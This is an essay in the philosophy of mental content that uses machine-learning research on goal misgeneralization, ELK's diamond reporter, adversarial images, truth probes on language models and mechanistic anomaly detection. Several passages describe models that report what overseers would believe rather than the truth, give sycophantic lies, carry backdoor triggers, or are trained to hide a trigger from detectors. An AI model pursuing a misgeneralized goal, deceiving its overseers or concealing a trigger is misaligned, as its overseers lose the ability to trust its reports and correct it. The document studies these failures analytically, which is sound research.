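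Researchers have since mostly studied how to break such coincidences. Langosco and colleagues had already found that agents did much better if the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it.

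A few exceptions in training are not always enough to teach an agent the right goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in simpler games, such as one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In two of their three games, agents trained in the standard way still pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels separated it from the right one.

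The reason is that training rarely produces the best possible agent, only one whose average score is within some margin ε of the best. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best. If α ≤ ε, training may stop with this mouse.

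Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train it on those. These methods did not always work, and one did worse than standard training in a game with keys and chests, where its estimate of the best possible score was inaccurate. When they do work, they do so by making the levels that separate the two goals more common. That is useful to engineers, but it replaces D with another distribution, so it does not show how a given D could select one of two coinciding contents.

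### The reporter and the diamond

Anyone who suspects that an agent is ignoring the coin can test this by moving it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) describes a correlation that the people training a model may be unable to break.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an automated vault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor predicts the results of a sequence of actions, and so what the vault's camera will show. A second network, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for them to tell what happened, and we can suppose that they label every one correctly.

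A reporter could learn either of two ways to give these answers. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that concerns the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. Because the labels are all correct, both reporters have the same training loss.

| What happens | The diamond is there | A human would judge that it is there | In the training data |
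|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber swaps it for a fake that no human could detect | No | Yes | No |

Let r be the state that leads a reporter to answer "yes". Over D, r covaries exactly as well with "the diamond is there" as with "a human would judge that it is there". If the human simulator answers "yes" in the case of the undetectable fake, its answer is false on the first content and true on the second. The proposal does not determine which content r has, although the diamond's owner has most reason to worry about this case.

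Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a related result about training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If a training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well on the training distributions, it may produce an agent that predicts what the evaluator will say. This can happen even if the evaluator was always right during training, as long as the evaluator would be wrong somewhere else. They prove only that this outcome is possible. Their theorem also doesn't determine what r means, because they assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them.

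There is a fact about how a trained reporter reaches its answers, but it plays no role in the proposal, which is based only on what r covaries with over D. A defender could try to break the tie by adding to the proposal.

### Simpler and more natural properties

She might say that when several properties covary equally well with r, r means the most natural one. Dan Lloyd held a theory of this kind, which Aizawa (1994) discusses in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*. On Lloyd's theory, a state represents whichever natural event is most probable given that state. Reproduction is a natural event that has fertilization, gestation and birth as parts, but no natural event includes both giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank account.

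Lloyd's example is a device with two light sensors whose fields of view overlap. It signals only when both sensors respond. A single light in the overlap would set it off, but so would two lights, one in each area that only one sensor covers. Lloyd excludes the pair of lights because it is two events, not one. If two natural events are equally probable, he says the state is ambiguous.

A rule like this might favour *dog* over *dog or fox*. It helps less with the diamond, because a person making a judgement seems as natural an event as a diamond staying where it is. The rule may also exclude too much. Aizawa points out that if only natural kinds can be represented, Lloyd's theory doesn't allow representations of cars or skyscrapers.

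Suppose we nevertheless agree that the diamond's presence is the more natural of the two. The rule then gives r this content in any model with the same training data, whatever the model does. But engineers could use the same scenarios and labels to train a model to predict what human observers would *think*. If a fake later fooled the observers and this model output "yes", the rule would imply that the model was wrong, even though it had predicted their judgement correctly.

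Perhaps the simplicity of the network's calculation matters, rather than the naturalness of the property. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty for complexity to the training loss. A human simulator needs a model of everything that people use to interpret the video, whereas a direct translator only needs to find the diamond in the predictor's calculations. But the human's model of the world has a fixed size, and the predictor's may be far more detailed. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, finding the diamond among them could be more complicated than simulating a person.

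Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the training scenarios are easy enough for a simulated person to interpret quickly. They also consider penalizing reporters that rely on the last things the predictor works out, such as the finished video. Their counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor then works out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond will be stolen, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

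These counterexamples show only what could happen, since Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one possible case in which it fails. Simplicity might favour the direct translator most of the time. But a theory of content must explain what a reporter's state r means even if training produces a human simulator, and such penalties don't explain this. They only influence which reporter training produces.

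### What later parts of the model do with a state

Millikan looked at how an organism uses a state. Landau and Keren recommend something similar for machine-learning models, and think that research into the models' mechanisms could identify which parts use a given state and for what. A theorist could then set aside information that is present in a state but has no effect. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein note that a probe might compute the positions on an Othello board from moves recorded in the model's activations, even if the model never computed those positions itself.

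In CoinRun, looking at how a state is used rules out some contents but not all. The agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward to expect and so guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This is a good reason to deny that the state behind the estimates means *coin*. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The critic's behaviour suggests the content *end wall*, while the actor's suggests *right*. If both relied on one state, the theorist would have to give that state two contents or explain why one part's use of it counts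 for more.

The reporter uses its state r only to produce the answer "yes", which fits either content. If another part of the system used r to predict the weight on the diamond's pedestal, that would favour the content about the diamond, because the weight depends on the diamond and not on what anyone believes. Using r to predict whether the owner would call the police would instead favour the content about beliefs, since her decision depends on what she believes. Use can therefore separate contents that coincide throughout D, but it does so by relying on these causal facts. Correlations in the training data wouldn't be enough, because the weight was correlated with people's judgements just as closely as with the diamond.

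### What the loss would have corrected

Fodor considered the reply that even if no fox appeared during training, the teacher would have corrected the child for calling one a dog. A training loss makes this idea more precise, since we can often calculate what the loss would have been on an input the model never received.

If the undetectable fake had come up in training, a person would have wrongly labelled it "yes", and the loss would have been lower for "yes" than for "no". Counterfactual correction therefore breaks the tie in favour of *a human would judge that the diamond is there*. Wrong labels that actually occur have the same effect. Christiano and colleagues observe that a single one would give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every optimal agent will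 be a simulator.

Better labels only postpone the problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting the person who operates the vault label the scenarios, since she knows how she has tampered with the camera. The loss would then penalize the reporter whenever its answer differed from her label. But she can't correctly label scenarios involving tampering that no human understands. To get the content *the diamond is there*, the theorist has to imagine labels that are right even in those cases. The theorist's only reason for imagining those labels, rather than the ones people would really have supplied, seems to be that she already takes r to be about the diamond.

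The same test gives a less believable result in CoinRun, where the game's program rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. An agent that ran past a moved coin during training would have missed its reward, so r should mean *the coin is that way*, and should be false whenever the agent heads for the end of the level instead. This lets us say that the agent makes a mistake, but it attributes a thought about coins to an agent that hardly responds to them.

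### Mistakes on ordinary inputs

In these cases r was never wrong on an input from D, but real models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels, those levels are part of D, so a mouse that ignores the cheese in them makes a mistake under normal conditions.

Suppose that r sends this mouse to the corner every time. If r means whatever it covaries with perfectly, it means *the corner is that way*, and there was no mistake. With a threshold of 0.95, r could mean either *the cheese is that way*, which is true 99% of the time, or *the corner is that way*, which is true every time. The threshold is also hard to justify. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why it should be 0.95 rather than 0.949, and the example of counting the foxes more heavily showed how easily a state can cross it.

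Roche and Sober asked whether another rule about probabilities could do better by testing theories on which the content of a perceptual belief depends only on how probable the belief and its possible causes are, given one another. They tested each theory on the disjunction problem and on what they call the *distality problem*, which is to explain why a belief is about a dog and not about the pattern on the retina or some other link in the causal chain. A theory passes a test if it gives the right content on at least one probability distribution that meets some modest conditions. The tests are therefore easy to pass, and a theory that fails one gives the wrong result on every such distribution.

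They started with eight theories, two of which turned out to be equivalent.

| The belief r has the content X if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| X is certain, given r | Fails | Fails |
| r is certain, given X | Passes | Fails |
| X and r make each other more probable | Passes | Fails |
| X is more probable than any rival, given r | Fails | Passes |
| r is more probable given X than given any rival | Passes | Fails |
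| r raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Passes | Fails |
| X raises the probability of r more than any rival does | Passes | Fails |

No theory passes both tests. Roche and Sober then combined the theories in 240 ways, requiring that several of the conditions hold together or that at least one does, and none of the combinations passed both tests.

The fourth theory in the table does not solve the disjunction problem, because if foxes ever cause r, then *dog or fox* is more probable given r than *dog* is.

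The fifth theory resembles Rupert's best test theory and avoids this result. P(r | dog or fox) is an average of P(r | dog) and P(r | fox), so if dogs cause r more reliably than foxes do, *dog* comes out ahead of the disjunction. But it has the same trouble with retinal patterns as Rupert's theory, and averaging explains why. Suppose that a dog produces a certain retinal pattern 80% of the time, that r occurs 90% of the time with the pattern and 10% of the time without it, and that dogs affect r only by way of the pattern. Then

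P(r | dog) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

while P(r | pattern) = 0.9. The theory implies that r means the pattern.

Someone might reply that dogs produce many different patterns, so given r, a dog may be more probable than any one pattern. This is how the fourth theory can pass the distality test. Roche and Sober answer that the disjunction of all these patterns may still be more probable than a dog.

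Roche and Sober did find one rule that passes both tests. Under this rule, the content of r is the X for which the square of X's probability given r most exceeds the square of X's overall probability. They admit that the rule looks strange and that they have no reason for using squares instead of cubes. The rule also fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem, in which dogs and foxes both make r more probable, as they presumably do. Roche and Sober still think it would be premature to give up on theories of this kind.

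On the frequency reading, the proposal about D is one of these theories, and choosing D carefully does not help it much. If the theorist keeps foxes out of D, *dog* and *dog or fox* covary equally well with r. The function reading is not purely probabilistic, because it also depends on why training kept r.

### Adversarial images

For a network that classifies photographs, the nearest cause of r is a pattern in the numbers that make up the image. Adversarial images show that such a pattern can change while the photograph still shows the same thing. For example, someone can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, but the network now confidently answers "cat".

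Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks make these errors because they respond to real patterns that people do not see. They define a feature f as any function that assigns a number to each image x, scaled so that its average is 0. With two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if

the average of y · f(x) is greater than 0.

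A feature is *robust* if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. Ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, robust or not. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature. This is also a difficulty for anyone who uses naturalness to decide what r means, because they must explain why what seems natural to people should matter to the content of a network's states.

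In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each training image, changed the image imperceptibly so that an ordinary network put it in that class, and labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set is full of errors, such as pictures of dogs labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these images did well at classifying unaltered photographs. The labels had no useful connection with anything visible in the pictures, so the network must have learned from imperceptible features that are also present in unaltered photographs.

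The alterations to the images must have carried information about what cats and dogs normally look like in a photograph, because the new network had no other way to get what the old one had learned from correct labels. This is true even if the new network was only copying the old one, which had determined how to alter the images.

When a network labels an altered photograph of a dog "cat", its state r is false if r means *cat*, but true if r means that the image has a certain imperceptible feature, because the alteration added that feature. Covariation does not settle which of these r means, a choice like the one between *food* and *small, dark, moving thing* for the frog. The function reading gives some support to *cat*, since responding to the feature lowered the loss only because images with the feature usually had the label "cat". The feature interpretation is also not available for every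 adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran has made some that do not exploit useful features, and the network's responses to those look like plain errors.

A third view is that some of these features are *artefacts*, regular effects of how an instrument interacts with the world. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. Someone who concludes that the horn itself has changed is mistaken, but a weather radar uses the same effect to measure speed correctly. If the features behind adversarial images are like this, it may be a mistake to ask whether r is true before we know what the rest of the network uses it for.

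Newer work suggests that non-robust features are not all of one kind. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are connected to robust features from accidental patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examines the 2019 proposal and describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

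This difference bears on what r means. If r responds to small fragments of cats' appearance, it is reasonable to say that r means *cat* and misrepresents an altered photograph of a dog, much as a person might mistake a fox in dim light for a cat. This is harder to say if r responds to an accident of the dataset, such as a trace left by the cameras used for most of the cat pictures. r could then covary with cats throughout D, but only because of how the pictures were taken.

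## How internal states behave when inputs change

If a network's state covaries with cats only because most of the cat pictures came from the same cameras, the correlation should disappear on pictures from other cameras. Researchers have run many such tests on language models, usually looking for a state that covaries with whether a statement is true.

### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, its activations. To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, run the model on each one, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

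score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Training sets the weights so that true statements score higher than false ones, without changing the language model. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie in that direction.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, then three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

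A probe's training data differ from the model's. A probe trained on sentences about cities may fail on sentences about medicines, even though the model learned from a lot of text about both. The sentences about medicines are out-of-distribution for the probe but in-distribution for the model, so conditions still count as normal under the proposal.

The probe could also fail without any state of the model changing its meaning. Suppose that a₁ is 1 when a sentence is true and −1 when it is false, and that a₂ is 1 when the sentence would be true without the word "not" and −1 when it wouldn't. In sentences without "not", a₁ and a₂ are always equal, so training on such sentences might produce a probe that classifies a sentence as true when a₁ + 2a₂ is positive. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its score is −1 + 2 = 1. "Paris is not in Spain" is true, but its score is 1 − 2 = −1. The probe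 misclassifies both sentences, even though a₁ still tracks whether they are true.

### Negated sentences

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on the same sentences with "not" added. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) confirms this and adds that the failure depends on the layer. Probes trained on the simplest factual sentences were almost perfect on sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. In the middle layers they worked well on both. According to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Bürger and colleagues proposed that the earlier failures occurred because truth involves two dimensions of the activations rather than one. This explanation resembles the example above.

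Sentences with "not" are common in any large collection of text, so they are in the model's training distribution. On the frequency reading, the early direction can't mean *this sentence is true*, because it doesn't covary with truth across sentences with and without "not". *This would be true without "not"* fits much better. The function reading might give the same content, if later layers combine the early direction with the word "not" to compute whether the whole sentence is true. But if the probe has mixed two states together, the model may never use the mixture, in which case the function reading gives it no content. The test shows that the probe's training data were too narrow, but it doesn't favour either reading.

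### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob, such as judging sums as if the first digit of the right answer were one higher. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* notes that Bob's answers are sometimes correct, although they always come from the same unreliable method.

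Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's prompts only. In these prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could have learned to detect either, much as a reporter could learn to report either the diamond or what people would believe about it. In Bob's prompts the two answers differ, and probes in the middle layers usually still detected the correct one, even though the model was about to give Bob's.

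They measured this by how much of a gap each probe closed:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, which is an AUROC of about 0.79 given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87. As a control, Mallen and colleagues tried probes with random weights, reversing any that scored below 0.5 on the training questions. A fair number of these tracked either the correct answer or Bob's, so one successful probe is weak evidence that a model has a special state for truth.

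Bob's prompts were new to the probe, but the model had trained on them. The frequency reading implies that the direction means something like *this answer is correct*, since it covaries with correctness in both kinds of prompt. For sums, the function reading plausibly agrees, because working out the right answer helps the model produce Bob's wrong one. This is less clear for questions about whether one sentence implies another, where Bob only checks for words such as "no" and "never". The direction doesn't help the model produce his answers there, so its function would have to come from Alice's prompts or from the model's original training. Both readings give the same content, so this result doesn't help us choose between them either.

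### Truth across datasets

Later studies have tested whether a probe trained on one subject works on others, with conflicting results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes transfer poorly between tasks, and that the directions they find are at right angles to one another. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that in the model Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU questions and tested on the other 30%.

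Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of training statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on definitions of words, which cover many topics, transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities. The choice of layer may matter too. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance, based on classifiers trained on true and false statements and tested on altered versions. The classifiers used whichever layer worked best for the original statements, so another layer might have done better on the altered ones.

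Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both general and specialized truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type of statement and transferred well to the others. But the probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. Their AUROC there was about 0.55. The honest and dishonest examples came in pairs with the same question and the same description of the user, so a probe could not succeed just by recognizing the question or the user.

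A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic lies. The activations therefore contained a direction that covaried with truthfulness across all of them, which the narrower probes had failed to find.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether models use such directions. They shifted Llama-8B's activations along each direction and measured the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, shifts along the specialized directions slightly strengthened this preference, but a shift along the general direction slightly weakened it.

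The frequency and function readings may give different answers here. The general direction covaries with truth over the widest range of inputs, so on the frequency reading it is the best candidate to mean *this is true*. But if the model never uses it to produce an answer, training presumably didn't keep it for that purpose, and on the function reading it may have no content. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because they differ on whether a state needs a use to have content. It is also weak evidence that the direction has no use, since the effects were small and a direction that doesn't help a model recall facts might still help it decide whether to agree with a user.

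von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. At first, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could have succeeded by noticing the instruction. As a control, they put the true answers after the character instructions as well, and many of the probes then failed.

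To find out what the probes had been detecting, von Klinski and colleagues made three datasets that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it.

| What usually accompanies truth | How the dataset separates them |
|---|---|
| Being a likely answer | Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes another false answer more likely |
| Agreeing with the character's beliefs | The character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to say so |
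| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and the correct answer is "(13)" while the wrong one is "[11]" |

Every earlier probe failed on at least one dataset. A new probe succeeded on all three datasets after training on elementary facts and on correct and incorrect answers that conflicted with instructions. This suggests that the models had a state that covaried with truth in these cases, and that the older probes had often detected something else.

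If an older probe's direction tracks obedience, we have no reason to say it means *true* and is wrong about the brackets. The function reading supports this conclusion if the direction helped the model follow instructions. To apply the frequency reading, we need to know how often truth and obedience went together in the model's training, and none of these experiments measured that. Researchers chose the test statements to separate the two properties, so a probe's score on them is not an estimate of P(p | r, D), where D is the training distribution.

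### Directions over a long conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a direction through a single conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers, and trained a probe to separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. For each question, they subtracted the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's, and added up the differences. A negative total means that the probe scores incorrect answers higher than correct ones on average.

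In the first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day", and the total became negative after a few reversed answers. The direction may have only ever tracked which answer the user expected, so the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data. The probe then had to find a direction that followed the correct answer in both settings. Next, they replayed one conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious, and another in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The new direction still worked for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but it reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation.

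The model's answers changed too. Before that conversation, it answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly. Afterwards it got none of them right, although it still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. The direction also reversed when Gemma produced its own side of the conversation about consciousness. When two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and the conversations also had much less effect on a much smaller version of Gemma.

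There are at least three ways to describe what happened:

1. The direction means *this is true*, and after the conversation the model misrepresents the facts about chakras.
2. The direction always meant something like *this is what the current speaker would say*, and the model has made no mistake.
3. The direction changed its meaning during the conversation, which is possible if models can acquire functions from a single prompt, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think.

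The argument between the chatbots favours the second description, and Lampinen and colleagues also think the model is playing a role. They found some support for the third when they pushed the model's activations towards "yes" just before it answered. This made "yes" more likely at the start, but less likely after the conversation about chakras. However, they pushed along a different direction from the one that had reversed, and the push still had its usual effect after the conversation about consciousness.

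The frequency reading fits the second description fairly well. Models learn from a great deal of text by people who say false things, so across the training data the direction may covary better with what a speaker would say than with what is true. Under the function reading, the right description depends on the stage of training. A model learning to predict an astrologer's words benefits from tracking what astrologers say. If later training for correct answers gave the direction a new function, the first description might be right. To find out, researchers would need to know when the direction appeared and what it did for the model at that stage. They could check this in Olmo 3, whose intermediate versions are public. For now, the reversal is compatible with both readings.

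### Asking whether the reason is normal

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022, proposes detecting abnormal conditions by looking at how a model produces its output instead of how common the input is. In ARC's diamond example, we start with trusted situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and find an explanation of why the model predicts that it will appear. For each new input, we then ask whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the picture stays the same, but now because the robber made a good copy and not because the diamond stayed where it was.

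On this view, an input is normal if the model handles it in the usual way, even if the input itself is unusual, and an ordinary input can be anomalous if the model handles it differently. This resembles Millikan's account of Normal conditions, but she relies on what helped an organism's ancestors, whereas ARC's trusted cases are those that people have checked. ARC also prefers to explain the model's predictions in terms of its weights and inputs, rather than give a "teleological" explanation, such as that the model predicts diamonds because it learned to match reality.

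Frequency still matters in ARC's method, because the same output can have many causes, and a few of them may be bad even among the trusted cases. ARC suggests choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might then be the complete set of good ones, and a new case is suspicious if at least one such set fails to explain it. Suppose ε is 2%, nobody tried to steal the diamond in 990 of 1,000 trusted cases, and a clever defence stopped a thief in the other 10. The absence of thieves accounts for 99% of the cases, which is above the 98% threshold, so it might be the only good reason. The method would then flag both tampering and the next clever defence as suspicious.

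ARC's possible solution is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A clever defence affects both the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has to fake each signal separately. Dretske similarly argued that an animal's state is about the common cause of several signs, not about any one of them.

ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, so researchers have tested simpler methods. Mallen and colleagues recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, and flagged prompts that produced an unusual pattern of responses. This separated Bob's prompts from Alice's very well, but the detector might only have been responding to a name other than Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each kind of character, and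 tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted prompts. This generally made detection harder. The best detectors were still excellent on arithmetic, but results on other subjects were mixed, and no method worked for every model and task.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success by making many small changes to a model's weights. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other. Their method was very good at detecting *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trained into a model. It even worked on a model trained to hide its trigger from detectors that examine activations. It also separated Alice's sums from Bob's perfectly, but this test used only the original two names, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

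Neither reading implies that Bob's answers are errors. The model was trained on his prompts, and answering them as he would lowered the loss. The state that produces the answer "True" therefore seems to mean something like *this character would accept the sum*. A detector treats Bob's prompts as anomalous only because researchers chose Alice's as the trusted ones, and they chose Alice's because her answers are correct. Like the label-based definition of in-distribution inputs, this choice assumes content.

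The two readings can disagree about backdoors. Suppose that a network learns from 5,000 photographs of planes, and that an attacker adds 50 photographs of other things, each with a small checkerboard in the corner and the label "plane". Let r be the state that produces the answer "plane", and suppose that it is active for all of these photographs and no others. Then

P(plane | r) = 5,000 / 5,050 ≈ 0.99.

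On the frequency reading with a threshold of 0.95, r means *plane*, and a checkerboard causes an error. The function reading gives a reason to say that r means *plane or checkerboard*, since responding to checkerboards lowered the loss, as responding to mislabelled foxes did.

A good detector could show that the network reaches "plane" by two different mechanisms. But that wouldn't show that one of them leads to mistakes, because r might have two functions, like the factory bell. We call the checkerboard an attack because we know what the network's owner wanted it to do.
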